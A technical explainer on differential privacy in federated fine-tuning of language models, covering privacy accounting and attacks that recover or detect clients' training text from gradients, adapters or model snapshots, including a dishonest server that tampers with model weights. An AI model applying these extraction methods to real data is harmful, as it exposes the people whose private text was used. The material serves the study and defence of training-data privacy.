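# Differential privacy in federated fine-tuning of language models, with shared weights and with shared responses

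## Federated fine-tuning and differential privacy in outline

Federated fine-tuning lets several parties adapt one language model together while each keeps its own text. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its text and sends a message about the result to a server. The server combines the messages and sends the combination back, and the cycle repeats. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a released message can depend on any one record, or any one person, in the data behind it. It is used in federated fine-tuning because clients compute their messages from private text, and someone who studies a message can sometimes recover some of that text. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) reports that this leakage gets worse as the models get larger.

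Until recently, clients nearly always sent model weights. In a newer design, they send only the text their models generate in response to a shared list of public prompts. Sending a few hundred paragraphs seems more private than sending a few hundred million numbers. That could mean that one can prove a stronger privacy guarantee, or that attackers learn less in practice, and either can be true without the other.

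Take ten hospitals, each with 5,000 clinical notes, that want a model good at summarising such notes. None of them may show its notes to the others or to the server. Most patients have one note, some have several, and a few have notes at two of the hospitals. (Those last two groups turn out to matter a lot for what a privacy guarantee means.)

### One round of training

The server starts each round by sending the current model to the clients. It can use all ten hospitals, but would pick a random sample if the clients were thousands of phones. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes, often for a single pass, and then subtracts the model it received from the trained model to get its weight update. The server averages the ten updates, adds the average to the current model, and begins the next round with the result. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, ran a loop of this kind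 with 1,000 simulated clients, for 200 rounds on classification tasks and 25 on summarisation.

Nobody wants to send a whole language model back and forth 200 times, so clients usually train a LoRA adapter instead (the name is short for low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is small, such as 8 or 32. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers, compared with d_in × d_out in W₀. In the federated version, as in *FedShield-LLM* (2025), every client has the same frozen base model and exchanges only the adapters with the server.

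An adapter is much smaller than the weights it adapts, but it can still be large. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose layers are 16,384 numbers wide. A square weight matrix of that width has about 268 million entries. A rank-32 adapter for it has 32 × (16,384 + 16,384), or about 1.05 million, which is 256 times fewer. If two such matrices in each of the model's 126 layers have adapters, there are 264 million trainable numbers in total. At two bytes each, that is a 504 MiB upload per client per round.

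An adapter of this sort counts as a weight update, as does any other message made of parameters or gradients. The other kind of message is the generated response. In a response-sharing protocol, such as the one Abourayya and colleagues propose, each hospital trains its model locally, runs it on a public prompt set, and sends the server only the answers. The server picks one answer per prompt, the consensus response, and returns it to all the hospitals as a training target. On the same paper's assumptions (1,024 prompts, 128 tokens per answer, two bytes per token), each hospital's upload is 256 KiB. The adapter directly records how training changed the model, while the responses show the effects only where the prompts probe it. But both are functions of the private notes, and the definition of differential privacy treats them alike.

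### The definition and its rules

Write M for the whole random procedure that turns a hospital's notes into whatever the hospital releases. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning two versions of the hospital's data that differ in one unit. In the form that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

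Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, including one particular note in the data can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. The same limit applies to leaving the note out, because the definition also holds with D and D′ swapped.

The δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that prints each note in full with probability δ, and otherwise releases nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet with 5,000 notes and δ = 1/5,000, it would print one patient's note on average. People therefore set δ below one over the number of records, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

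Much of a guarantee's meaning depends on what is chosen as "one unit". Under record-level DP, neighbours differ in one training example, here one note. (Papers also differ on whether to remove the note or replace it with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so switching from the first convention to the second can double ε.) Under user-level DP, neighbours differ in everything one person or one client contributed. With phones, the person and the client are usually the same, since a phone has one owner. A hospital, however, is one client with many patients. Protecting a patient means hiding a handful of notes, while protecting the client means hiding whether a hospital with 5,000 notes took part.

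*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) stresses that record-level DP gives people with more records weaker protection. The privacy loss for a patient with four notes can be up to four times the stated ε, so a record-level ε of 2 becomes 8 for that patient, and δ grows as well. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved that for identical copies the worst case under pure DP (δ = 0) is strictly milder than this multiplication suggests, but still gets worse with every copy.

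The usual way to satisfy the definition is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a computed value. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its notes mention a certain drug. One note changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity Δ, the largest change one note can cause, is 1. The hospital adds noise with standard deviation σ. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the ratio μ = Δ/σ determines the strength of the protection. With σ = 2, μ is 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ according to a conversion table in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025). An error of about 2 is negligible in a count over 5,000 notes. In training, however, one unusual note can change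 the gradient by any amount, so DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, first clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and then adds noise to the sum.

Under the post-processing rule, computing anything from a DP output without using the private data again causes no further privacy loss. The hospital can round its noisy count, chart it or feed it to a forecasting program without weakening the guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the notes. Kairouz and colleagues derive the rule from the fact that an attacker given the original output could do the same processing themselves.

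Composition bounds the total privacy loss when a hospital uses the same notes more than once. If it makes k releases from the same data, each (ε, δ)-DP, the whole series is (kε, kδ)-DP, so twenty-five rounds at ε = 0.5 add up to 12.5. This sum is pessimistic, and accepting a slightly larger δ gives a much smaller ε. For Gaussian noise, the total can be calculated by adding the squares of μ. A round with ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a μ of 0.14, so twenty-five rounds have a μ of √25 × 0.14 = 0.70, which converts back to an ε of about 3 for the same data and noise.

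Each note is held by only one hospital, so having ten hospitals does not multiply the privacy loss by ten. However, a patient with a note in each of two hospitals incurs the loss twice.

### What a given epsilon allows an attacker

Epsilon is hard to read on its own, but it converts into limits on membership inference, the attack that decides whether a given record was in the training data. Say an attacker holds a copy of one patient's note and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. The attacker looks at the hospital's output and answers yes or no. Let S in the definition be the set of outputs that make the attacker answer yes. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate, TPR (how often the attacker says yes when the note was there), Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, FPR (how often the attacker says yes when it wasn't), and the definition reads

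TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the "no" answers gives a second limit, which is that TPR is also at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR). *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states the two limits together. Both hold regardless of the attacker's computing power or side knowledge. Conversely, Kairouz and colleagues show that a procedure is (ε, δ)-DP if no attacker can exceed these limits for any pair of neighbours.

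With δ near zero, the two limits are straight lines that cross where FPR is 1/(1 + e^ε) and TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The area beneath them is the largest possible AUC, which is also e^ε/(1 + e^ε). AUC measures an attack's performance over all thresholds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is certainty. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same expression as the limit on an attacker's accuracy when half the candidate records are members, and *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) shows that for every ε, some DP algorithm reaches this limit. Proving a lower limit therefore requires knowing more about the algorithm than its ε.

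| ε | Largest TPR at 1% FPR | Largest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.9997 |

Mehmood and colleagues test the budgets in the bottom three rows and label ε = 2 "strong". At ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 2,981, so the first limit exceeds 99% even at a false-positive rate of one in 3,000. Taken at face value, a guarantee of ε = 8 does not rule out an attack that is almost never wrong.

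Such an attack usually doesn't exist, though, partly because a single (ε, δ) pair is a poor summary of the noise's effect. Gomez and colleagues took an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and computed the limit on attacks from the actual noise. At a 10% false-positive rate, the maximum true-positive rate was 61%, whereas the pair alone would allow more than 99.9%. *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy* (2021) shows that for Gaussian noise the worst-case AUC depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to noise; the μ of 1.57 that fits this classifier gives an AUC of about 0.87. Terada and colleagues did a similar analysis of the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 had alarmed people. They found that at a 1% false-positive rate the underlying guarantee is as strong as a pure ε of 4.25, which would still let a worst-case attacker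 recognise up to 70% of members.

The worst case also allows the attacker to know every record in the dataset except the one in question. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of candidate records but not which half of them were used for training. An algorithm can give protection equivalent to ε = 0.69 against this attacker without satisfying the full definition of differential privacy for any finite ε.

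Measurements consistently show that DP training with a large ε protects data better than its formal guarantee implies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each and then tried to get four small models to reproduce them. Without DP, two of the models reproduced at least half of the values that appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four reproduced any of the values, even those that appeared 50 times. For a value with 50 copies, a record-level ε of 5 formally guarantees only ε = 250, which places no meaningful limit on leakage. The protection they observed was therefore measured against particular attacks, not proven, and a better attack could overturn the result.

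Even ε = 8 makes a long random secret hard to extract. Che and colleagues show that the same kind of limit applies to extraction, with the chance of guessing the secret blind in place of the false-positive rate. For a random ten-digit number, that chance is one in ten billion. Multiplying it by 2,981 and adding δ = 10⁻⁵ limits the attacker's chance of recovering the number in one guess to about one in 100,000, nearly all of it due to δ. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a blind guess is already right half the time, so ε = 8 adds no useful protection.

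*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) warns that AUC can mislead as a measure of privacy. For example, an attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else has an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate reveals such an attack, so a careful audit reports both measures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

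Differential privacy does not hide facts common to the whole population. If notes at all ten hospitals show that a drug causes a rash, the model will learn this, as training intends, and an observer can then infer something about a patient who takes the drug. The same inference would work if that patient had never visited any of the hospitals, so it is not a leak under the definition. Record-level DP doesn't hide facts about a whole hospital either. If half of one hospital's notes concern HIV, that pattern remains visible after any single note is removed.

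Differential privacy (DP) does not forbid an output that resembles somebody's private text. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that a DP procedure may emit text close in meaning to a rare record, provided it would have been nearly as likely to do so without that record. They propose a separate protection for rare texts on top of DP. A patient who reads text very similar to her own history may not be reassured that it was nearly as likely to appear without her record.

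The guarantee protects the clients' data but not the server's model. If the server sends its weights to ten hospitals, all of them can see the weights. The guarantee also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which a client sends messages designed to damage the model or plant a hidden trigger in it. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) treats poisoning as a problem for separate defences. This makes sense, because a malicious message made without using any patient's notes reveals nothing about them and is therefore perfectly private.

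### Who might be looking

The server has access to the most information. In each round it receives a separate message from every hospital, and it can compare each message with the one the same hospital sent in the previous round. For weight updates, a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation hides the individual messages from the server and reveals only their sum.

The other clients know what they sent and see what the server sends back, which is the combined adapter in one design and the consensus responses in the other. A hospital can remove its own adapter from an average of ten to get the average of the other nine. If the federation had only two members, it would get its partner's adapter exactly. A consensus response is one hospital's answer, passed on word for word but without the hospital's name.

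Later users see only the finished model, either by prompting it or by downloading its weights. Che and colleagues note that a guarantee about the released model does not extend to someone who observed the training, unless the analysis also covers the intermediate messages. A hospital could truthfully advertise ε = 2 for the final model and still have no guarantee against the server that collected its updates.

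*Simple Yet Effective* (2025) adds a second distinction, between semi-honest observers, who follow the protocol and study whatever they receive, and malicious ones, who may also tamper with the protocol. Proofs in this area often assume semi-honest observers. That assumption seems fair for ten hospitals under contract with one another, but it is harder to defend for a thousand anonymous phones.

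## What weight updates and LoRA adapters reveal without noise

A client computes its weight update from gradients. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the training loss changes as that weight changes, and each training step moves the weights slightly against their gradients. In the layers that hold most of a language model's weights, the gradient is computed directly from the model's representation of the training text, so an update without noise can reveal that text.

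### Why a gradient contains its inputs

Most of the weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector x, called a hidden embedding, which is the model's internal representation of one token (a word or part of a word), and outputs y = Wx. During training, the client also computes an error signal δ for each token, which lists how the loss would change with each number in y. Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, write the gradient of W as a sum over the batch, meaning the examples that go through the model in one step. For a batch of p tokens it is

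G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₚxₚᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of x. If the batch held a single token, anyone who saw G could recover x up to a scale factor.

With two tokens, the rows are mixtures. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

x₁ = (1, 0, 2) with δ₁ = (1, −1), and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with δ₂ = (2, 1).

The first row of G is x₁ + 2x₂ = (1, 2, 4), and the second is −x₁ + x₂ = (−1, 1, −1). The server receives only these two rows. They span the same plane as the inputs, although neither row is an input. This plane consists of all vectors whose third number is twice the first plus the second.

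Now suppose the server has a candidate text and wants to know whether the client trained on it. The server has the model, so it can compute the candidate's embedding. If that embedding is (1, 0, 2), it lies in the plane, and subtracting twice the second row from the first and dividing by 3 gives exactly x₁. If it is (1, 1, 1), it lies outside. The nearest point in the plane is (1/3, 2/3, 4/3), and the leftover differences add up to 4/3. (A text with embedding x₁ + x₂ would pass wrongly. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, though, a hundred tokens span such a thin slice of the space that unrelated text has practically no chance of landing in it.)

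The same thing happens in LoRA. The gradient of A is the sum of the terms (Bᵀδ)xᵀ, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of the full input vectors x. But A has only r rows, so its gradient contains at most r independent directions. At rank 32, sixteen clinical notes of 200 tokens each would mix 3,200 embeddings into 32 rows, and no algebraic method could separate them. A small rank therefore gives some accidental protection against a server that only observes the updates.

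Earlier attacks ran into this limit. LAMP, from 2022, searched for text whose gradient matched the one the client sent. DAGER, from 2024, instead applied the span test to every token in the vocabulary at every position, and could recover text exactly. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that DAGER needs a batch with no more tokens than the LoRA rank, typically between 1 and 64. Newer attacks try to get around such limits, including one in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) that recovers training text when clients share only adapters. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failures of earlier attacks may understate the risk.

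### Testing one text against one gradient

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the span test into a membership attack called ProjRes. The attacker, a semi-honest server, computes the candidate's embedding, projects it onto the span of one client's gradient, and adds up the leftover differences. If the total is near zero, the attack classifies the candidate as a member. The server needs only one round's gradient and no training of its own.

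In the main experiments, 30 clients trained with batches of 16 examples, and the attacker judged 100 members and 100 non-members. The clients trained bottleneck modules, an older relative of LoRA that inserts small two-layer networks into a frozen model. The AUCs were:

| Model | CoLA | SST | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
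| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

On the two largest models, none of seven earlier attacks scored above 0.67 on any dataset. ProjRes does worse on long texts because they put more tokens into the gradient, and IMDB's film reviews are about thirty times as long as CoLA's sentences. Yelp's tips are shorter on average than SST's sentences but vary more in length, and the software pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest. This padding has much the same effect as longer text.

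Larger batches weaken the attack too, but slowly. On Qwen2.5-14B with SST, Deng and colleagues found that the AUC stayed at 1.000 up to a batch size of 64 for all five kinds of trainable module they tried. At a batch size of 1,024, it was still 0.958 for LoRA but fell to 0.637 for a bottleneck module of the same size, whose activation function switches off some of its neurons.

The AUC of 0.958 for LoRA is poor evidence about an adapter of rank 32, because the "LoRA" in this test had 2,560 neurons, which amounts to a rank of 2,560, far above the usual range. Deng and colleagues prove that the test is exact only while the number of embeddings is below the layer's input width and no greater than its number of outputs. For LoRA's A matrix, the number of outputs is the rank. The sixteen clinical notes above contain a hundred times as many embeddings as a rank of 32 allows. In the experiments,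 the attack weakened gradually past the limit, so a low-rank adapter may still leak some information.

ProjRes also assumes that a client sends the gradient of a single batch, whereas the hospitals in the running example train on all their notes before sending anything. With plain gradient descent, their update is still a sum of outer products, but the sum covers the tokens of 5,000 notes.

Deng and colleagues set secure aggregation aside because it adds too much overhead, but even with it, the server could probably still detect that one of the participants held a given text. If ten hospitals each send the gradient of 16 examples, the sum is the gradient of one batch of 160, up to a scale factor. In the SST test, every module still gave an AUC of at least 0.94 at a batch size of 256. Secure aggregation would, however, hide which hospital held the text.

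### Whether the attack survives differential privacy

Deng and colleagues' measurements do not support their claim that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy. They clipped gradients to a length of 1, added Gaussian noise at four scales, and attacked BERT-Base on CoLA with batches of 1 to 16 examples. Without a defence, the model's accuracy was about 91%.

They give no ε, but one can calculate it. If the noise is added to a sum of clipped gradients, as in DP-SGD, one example can change the sum by at most 1, so μ, the ratio of sensitivity to noise, is 1 divided by the noise scale. The second column below gives the resulting ε for one gradient, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

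| Noise scale | ε for one gradient | AUC after one epoch | AUC later in training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5,400 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.55–1.00 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 92 | 0.54–1.00 | 0.52–0.58 | 51% |
| 1 | about 4.4 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.52 | 51% |
| 1.5 | about 2.8 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50–0.55 | 56% |

At a scale of 0.01, the noise is a hundredth of the largest contribution one example can make. Even ε = 8 permits an attack that is almost never wrong, so an ε of 5,400 rules out nothing. The attack that survives this noise is therefore an attack on gradients with almost no protection. The attacker does no better than guessing at the two scales where the guarantee starts to be meaningful.

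The row for 0.1 is less clear-cut. After one epoch, the AUC was still 1.000 for single examples and 0.911 for pairs, and it came close to 0.5 only with larger batches or later in training. Yet this noise stopped most of the attacks, even though an ε of 92 gives no meaningful formal guarantee. This fits the general pattern that DP training protects better in practice than its guarantee implies.

Noise pushes the rows of G out of the span of the embeddings, which breaks a test that relies on an exact fit. An attacker who expected noise could look for the best-fitting span instead, and might learn more from the same gradients. Deng and colleagues list noise-aware versions of the attack as future work. Later in training, at a noise scale of 0.01, the AUC was 0.551 for a batch of one and 0.996 for a batch of four. A single example should be the easiest to detect, so the gradient probably still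 contained the information and the test missed it, which suggests that a noise-aware attack could do better.

The accuracy column supports a more modest version of the paper's complaint, that no noise scale in this experiment both stopped the attack and left a useful model, because 51% accuracy on a two-way task is close to chance. However, the batches were small, and a fixed amount of noise does the most damage to small batches, so the experiment is weak evidence about what well-tuned private training can achieve.

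Pruning, in which clients send only the largest entries of the gradient, had a milder trade-off between accuracy and privacy. When clients sent the top 1%, accuracy was 88% and the attack's AUC was 0.73 for a batch of one and 0.54 for a batch of 16. But pruning gives no guarantee that limits what a different attack could extract.

### Removing the exposed matrix

In FISGuard, Jiang and Shen's defence, the server runs the frozen base model on public text before training and finds the r directions in which the embeddings vary most. It uses these directions as the LoRA matrix A, which stays frozen. Clients train and send only B, whose gradient is the sum of the terms δ(Ax)ᵀ, so the updates expose each embedding x only after A has compressed it to r numbers.

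In the worked example, let A keep the first two numbers of each embedding. The members become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the outsider becomes (1, 1). The gradient of B has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), which span every possible pair of numbers. Members and outsiders therefore all fit perfectly, and ProjRes cannot tell them apart. Jiang and Shen prove that the attack's AUC is exactly 0.5 whenever the gradient of B has full rank r. Full rank requires, among other things, at least r independent embeddings in the batch, so a small rank, which gave only accidental protection before, is now an advantage.

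With the defence, ProjRes had an AUC near 0.5 in most of the 12 configurations tested, which combined three datasets, two models, and both LoRA and bottleneck modules. Accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model.

Jiang and Shen state that their theorem covers only the ProjRes score and is neither a DP guarantee nor a general defence against membership inference. In the worked example, the columns of B's gradient, (1, −1) and (2, 1), are exactly the two error signals δ₁ and δ₂. A server that can compute a candidate's error signal could look for it in those columns. Because B's gradient contains no randomness, a single private note can still change it in a way that an attacker might recognise.

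### When the server tampers with the model

The attacks so far assume that the server sends out an honest model. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, studied a dishonest server, which can choose the trainable weights so that one neuron responds only to a particular target text. If the client's gradient for that neuron is nonzero, the client has the text. Vu and colleagues proved that this attack is always right for two fully connected layers without noise.

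MineGrad recovers text that the server has never seen. The server alters both the base model and the LoRA matrices so that each column of B's gradient is almost exactly one token's embedding multiplied by a known factor. A rank of 4 exposes four tokens per layer, so four layers expose sixteen. Sami and colleagues found that the attack recovered as much from rank 2 across several layers as from rank 16 in one layer, so choosing a small rank does not protect against such a server.

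The attack recovered 16-token texts from five datasets perfectly or almost perfectly for three of four BERT-type models, and slightly less well for the fourth. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of 8 texts and 42–52% from batches of 64. Recovery fell to about 80% for longer texts of 32 tokens, but improved when the server also altered the model's word embeddings.

Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. The server can send the altered matrices to its target and zeros to everyone else, so only the target contributes to the relevant part of the sum. With 100 clients and texts of 16 tokens, Sami and colleagues recovered every token this way.

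Noise alone, even with a standard deviation of 1, did not stop the attack either, because a tampered model can produce gradients so large that this noise is negligible. The attack failed once clients also clipped their gradients to 1. Without clipping, the sensitivity has no limit, so no amount of noise gives a finite ε.

A practical weakness of the attack is that the altered model is useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues reply that a phone trains in the background and that one round is enough. That is plausible for phones, but ten hospitals that start from a well-known public model could detect the alteration by comparing their copy with the publisher's.

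### What another client can extract

A curious client sees only the combined model from each round it joins. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) showed that these intermediate snapshots leak more than the finished model. A model memorises a client's secrets most strongly in the rounds when that client takes part and partly forgets them afterwards, so an attacker can recover more of them by keeping old snapshots.

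They simulated 100 clients over 700 rounds, with 20 clients in each round and five local passes over the data. The models included Gemma-2b with LoRA at rank 16, so this is evidence about adapters of ordinary size. They planted 200 invented secrets, such as phone and card numbers, in the victims' text. The attacker knew the words before each secret, prompted the model with them, and succeeded if one of the model's three most likely continuations contained the secret.

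The attacker first identified the snapshots from rounds that included a victim. It then altered its own copies of those snapshots, exaggerating the changes in the layers that store unusual text. This recovered 125 of the 200 secrets from Gemma without interfering with training. Sending tampered updates during training raised the number to 137, and having the server pass on the victims' own updates raised it to 142, or 71%.

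Rashid and colleagues also tested defences on 125 sensitive strings that occur naturally in Enron's emails. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Defence | Strings recovered, of 125 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Encrypted aggregation | 64 | 67.3 |
| DP training, ε = 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
| Removing recognisable secrets from the text | 41 | 55.3 |
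| DP training, ε = 2 | 29 | 87.7 |

The last row is surprising because, if ε = 2 covered the whole training run, the extraction limit of Che and colleagues would leave an attacker almost no chance of guessing a phone number. Many of the strings occur more than once in the emails, which weakens record-level protection, but two to four copies are not enough to explain 29 recoveries of strings that are hard to guess. Perhaps some were easy to guess, or ε covered fewer than all 700 rounds. The Enron emails are also public, so the base model may already have been trained on some of the strings, and private fine-tuning cannot protect those.

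Encrypted aggregation made almost no difference because this attacker needs only the combined model.

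## Differentially private training and where the noise is added

MineGrad's tampered models could still extract text from noisy gradients unless the clients also clipped the gradients. Both standard methods of private training start by clipping. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each training example, while DP federated averaging clips each client's whole update. This choice determines whether the guarantee protects a single example, such as one note, or all of a client's data. It also affects whom the clients have to trust, because someone handles the gradients or updates before the noise is added.

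### Clipping each example

DP-SGD comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In a federation, each hospital runs it on its own notes:

1. Take a batch of notes and compute a separate gradient for each note.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, and leave the shorter ones alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every number in the sum, where z is the noise multiplier.
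5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights against the result.
6. After some number of steps, send the weight update to the server.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and two notes have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.6, 0). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), and the second stays as it is. The sum is (1.2, 0.8). Removing either note changes the sum by at most 1, whatever the note contains, so the hospital knows how large a change the noise has to hide.

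Private training should clip each note's gradient before adding the gradients together. Ordinary training often clips the averaged gradient instead, to keep training stable. *Differentially Private Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Model Using Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DP-LoRA, an early method for private federated fine-tuning, and its formulas also clip the average. One extreme note can then reverse the direction of the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C, where C is the clipping threshold. If 16 notes are clipped separately, removing one changes the average by at most C/16. Clipping the average therefore requires up to 32 times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

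With DP-SGD, each hospital adds noise to its gradients before sharing anything. By the post-processing rule, everything computed from the noisy gradients has the same record-level guarantee. This guarantee limits what the server, the other hospitals and later users can learn about a patient's note, even if the server is dishonest, so the patient has to trust only the hospital that already holds the note.

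### Accounting for one hospital by hand

Suppose a hospital takes 100 training steps, uses all 5,000 notes in every step, and sets z to 20. The noise in each number of the sum is then 20C, and dividing by 5,000 leaves 0.004C in the average gradient.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, measure privacy loss with a single number, ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is the squared sensitivity divided by twice the squared standard deviation. Here the sensitivity is C (counting the removal of a note, not its replacement) and the standard deviation is zC, so one step has ρ = 1/(2z²). The ρ of successive steps simply adds up, so for T steps

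ρ = T/(2z²) = 100/(2 × 20²) = 0.125.

A second formula converts the total to ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, where ln(1/δ) is 11.51,

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.125 + 2√(0.125 × 11.51) ≈ 2.5.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of communication rounds, because it already assumes that an observer sees the noisy gradient of every step. The guarantee is the same whether the hospital reports after each step or after every twenty-fifth.

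The result slightly overestimates the privacy loss. On the μ scale, the 100 steps have μ = √100/20 = 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 2. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that the order of calculation also matters for other kinds of noise. If only the ρ of each release is known, converting each ρ to μ before combining them gives a tighter total than adding the ρ values and converting the sum.

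### Patients with several notes

The ε of 2.5 protects one note. Removing a patient with four notes can change the sum by 4C, and because ρ depends on the square of the sensitivity, it grows sixteenfold, to 2. The same formula then gives

ε = 2 + 2√(2 × 11.51) ≈ 11.6.

This is more than four times 2.5 because δ stays at 10⁻⁵ here instead of growing.

A calculation from the noise level gives the best possible attack on a single note an AUC of 0.64 and a detection rate of 3.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. For the patient with four notes, the AUC can reach 0.92 and the detection rate 37%. A hospital that advertises ε = 2.5 may therefore give little protection to its most frequent patients, who are often the sickest.

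A patient's ε also depends on where their notes are held. It is 5.3 for two notes at the same hospital, but only 3.6 for one note at each of two hospitals. Two notes at the same hospital can shift the same sum in the same direction, which doubles the signal while noise is added only once. When the notes are at different hospitals, the attacker gets two weaker signals, each with its own noise.

Hospitals can fix most of this, since they know which notes belong to whom. A hospital can add up the gradients of all of a patient's notes and clip the total to C. Every patient then has an ε of 2.5 at that hospital, no matter how many notes they have. However, each note of a frequent patient has less influence on the model.

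### Training on random batches

Few hospitals would use all their notes in every step, because it is slow. If each step uses a random tenth of them, a given note is absent from most steps, and an observer can't tell which ones. *Lap2* (2026) describes the resulting reduction in privacy loss as quadratic in the sampling rate, so using a tenth of the notes cuts the loss per step to roughly a hundredth.

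The hospital can use this saving to add less noise. With 500 notes per step and z = 2, the noise in the average gradient is 2C/500 = 0.004C, the same as before, and 100 steps give roughly the same guarantee. So for a fixed number of steps, sampling leaves the trade-off between noise and privacy roughly unchanged and cuts the computation to a tenth.

The saving depends on drawing batches at random in the way the proof assumes. Standard accounting assumes each example enters the batch independently, so batch sizes vary, and an unusually large batch can exhaust a phone's memory. Ahmadi, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Implementing Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, fine-tuned BERT with an accounting method for fixed-size batches. Average accuracy was 1.33% lower than with the standard method at ε = 10 and 1.9% lower at ε = 6.

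The choice of batch also has to stay secret. This is easy when a hospital picks notes internally but harder when a server picks clients, because the choice is visible to the server.

### Clipping each client's whole update

A phone keyboard is a bad fit for record-level DP. One user may type thousands of sentences, and for a user with 1,000 training examples, ρ grows a millionfold. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, considered this cost prohibitive and protected the whole user directly. Their algorithm, DP federated averaging, works as follows:

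1. The server picks each client independently with a fixed probability and sends it the current model.
2. Each chosen client trains on its text in the ordinary way, without noise, for as many steps as it likes.
3. The client shrinks its whole update to length C if it is longer.
4. The server adds up the updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC, once, to the sum.
5. The server divides by the expected number of clients and applies the result to the model.

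Step 5 divides by the expected number of clients because dividing by the actual number would let one client's presence change the weight of every other client's update, which would make the sensitivity harder to limit.

In their main experiment, on public text from 763,430 users, a model trained with differential privacy (ε = 4.6, δ = 10⁻⁹) matched the 17.5% next-word accuracy of a model trained without it. Private training took about 60 times as much computation, mostly because each round used 5,000 users instead of 100 to make the noise small relative to the sum of their updates.

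Ten hospitals are too few to hide whether any one of them took part and still leave a useful update. Keeping the same ρ of 0.125 over 25 rounds requires z = 10. The noise in each number of the sum then has a standard deviation of 10C, while the entire sum of ten clipped updates has a length of at most 10C. For an adapter with a million numbers, the result would be almost pure noise. Hospitals under contract with one another rarely need to hide their participation, however, and protecting each patient requires less noise and is more relevant.

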